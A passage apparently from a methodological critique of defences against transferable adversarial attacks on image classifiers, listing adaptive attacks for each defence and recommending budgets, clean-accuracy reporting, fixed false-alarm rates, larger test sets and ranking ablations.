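| Luring decoy | Use a loss that raises all wrong classes equally, and also target the class that the decoy ranks last |
| ADP ensemble | Attack the averaged output with many steps and restarts |
| Flattened scores | Start from varied points and use a loss based on the gap between logits |
| Output codes | Attack the distances to the codes directly |
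| Altered service scores | Compare copies trained on scores, copies trained on labels, and a model trained without queries |
| Purifier | Include a strong purifier in the source |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend perturbation budgets of 4/255 for untargeted attacks and 16/255 for targeted ones. Reporting results across a range of budgets would be even better, since it can expose a broken attack. Testing random noise of the same size would show how much of the error comes from damage to the image alone.

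The rule of counting only pictures that every model classifies correctly before the attack is sensible for measuring transfer, but it hides any accuracy the defence loses on clean pictures. If a decoy misclassifies 6% more clean pictures than the original model, those pictures drop out of the comparison. Clean accuracy on the full test set therefore has to be reported with the attack results.

They also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target, to avoid mistaking a robust target for a dissimilar one. This ratio depends on the strength of the direct attack. Between the two robust transformers, PGD and OPS transferred almost equally well, at 13.6% and 13.8%, but their direct success rates were 42.0% and 17.4%, so the ratio is 32% for PGD and 79% for OPS. A defence that weakens direct attacks by degrading its own gradients would also inflate the ratio, so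 the direct attack should be the strongest available.

For each altered picture, the test should record whether the target model is correct, makes the same mistake as the source model, or makes a different one. If the system can reject pictures, the test should also count false alarms, which are clean pictures it wrongly flags. The fairest comparison sets every detector to the same false-alarm rate, such as 5%. A detector that flags a picture whenever two models disagree has no threshold to adjust, but the researchers could add one by requiring the models' probabilities to differ by more than a chosen amount.

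Tests need many images because the remaining differences are small. With 500 images, a measured transfer rate of 6% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Adding a defence to adversarial training might change the transfer rate from ordinary source models by only that much. With 5,000 images, the margin is about 0.7 points.

The last control should test whether the ranking itself matters, by comparing each method with a version that disturbs the wrong classes equally strongly but ignores their original order. For example, a luring decoy could push down a random wrong class. If the version that ignores the order prevents as much transfer as the original method, the protection doesn't come from the ranking.
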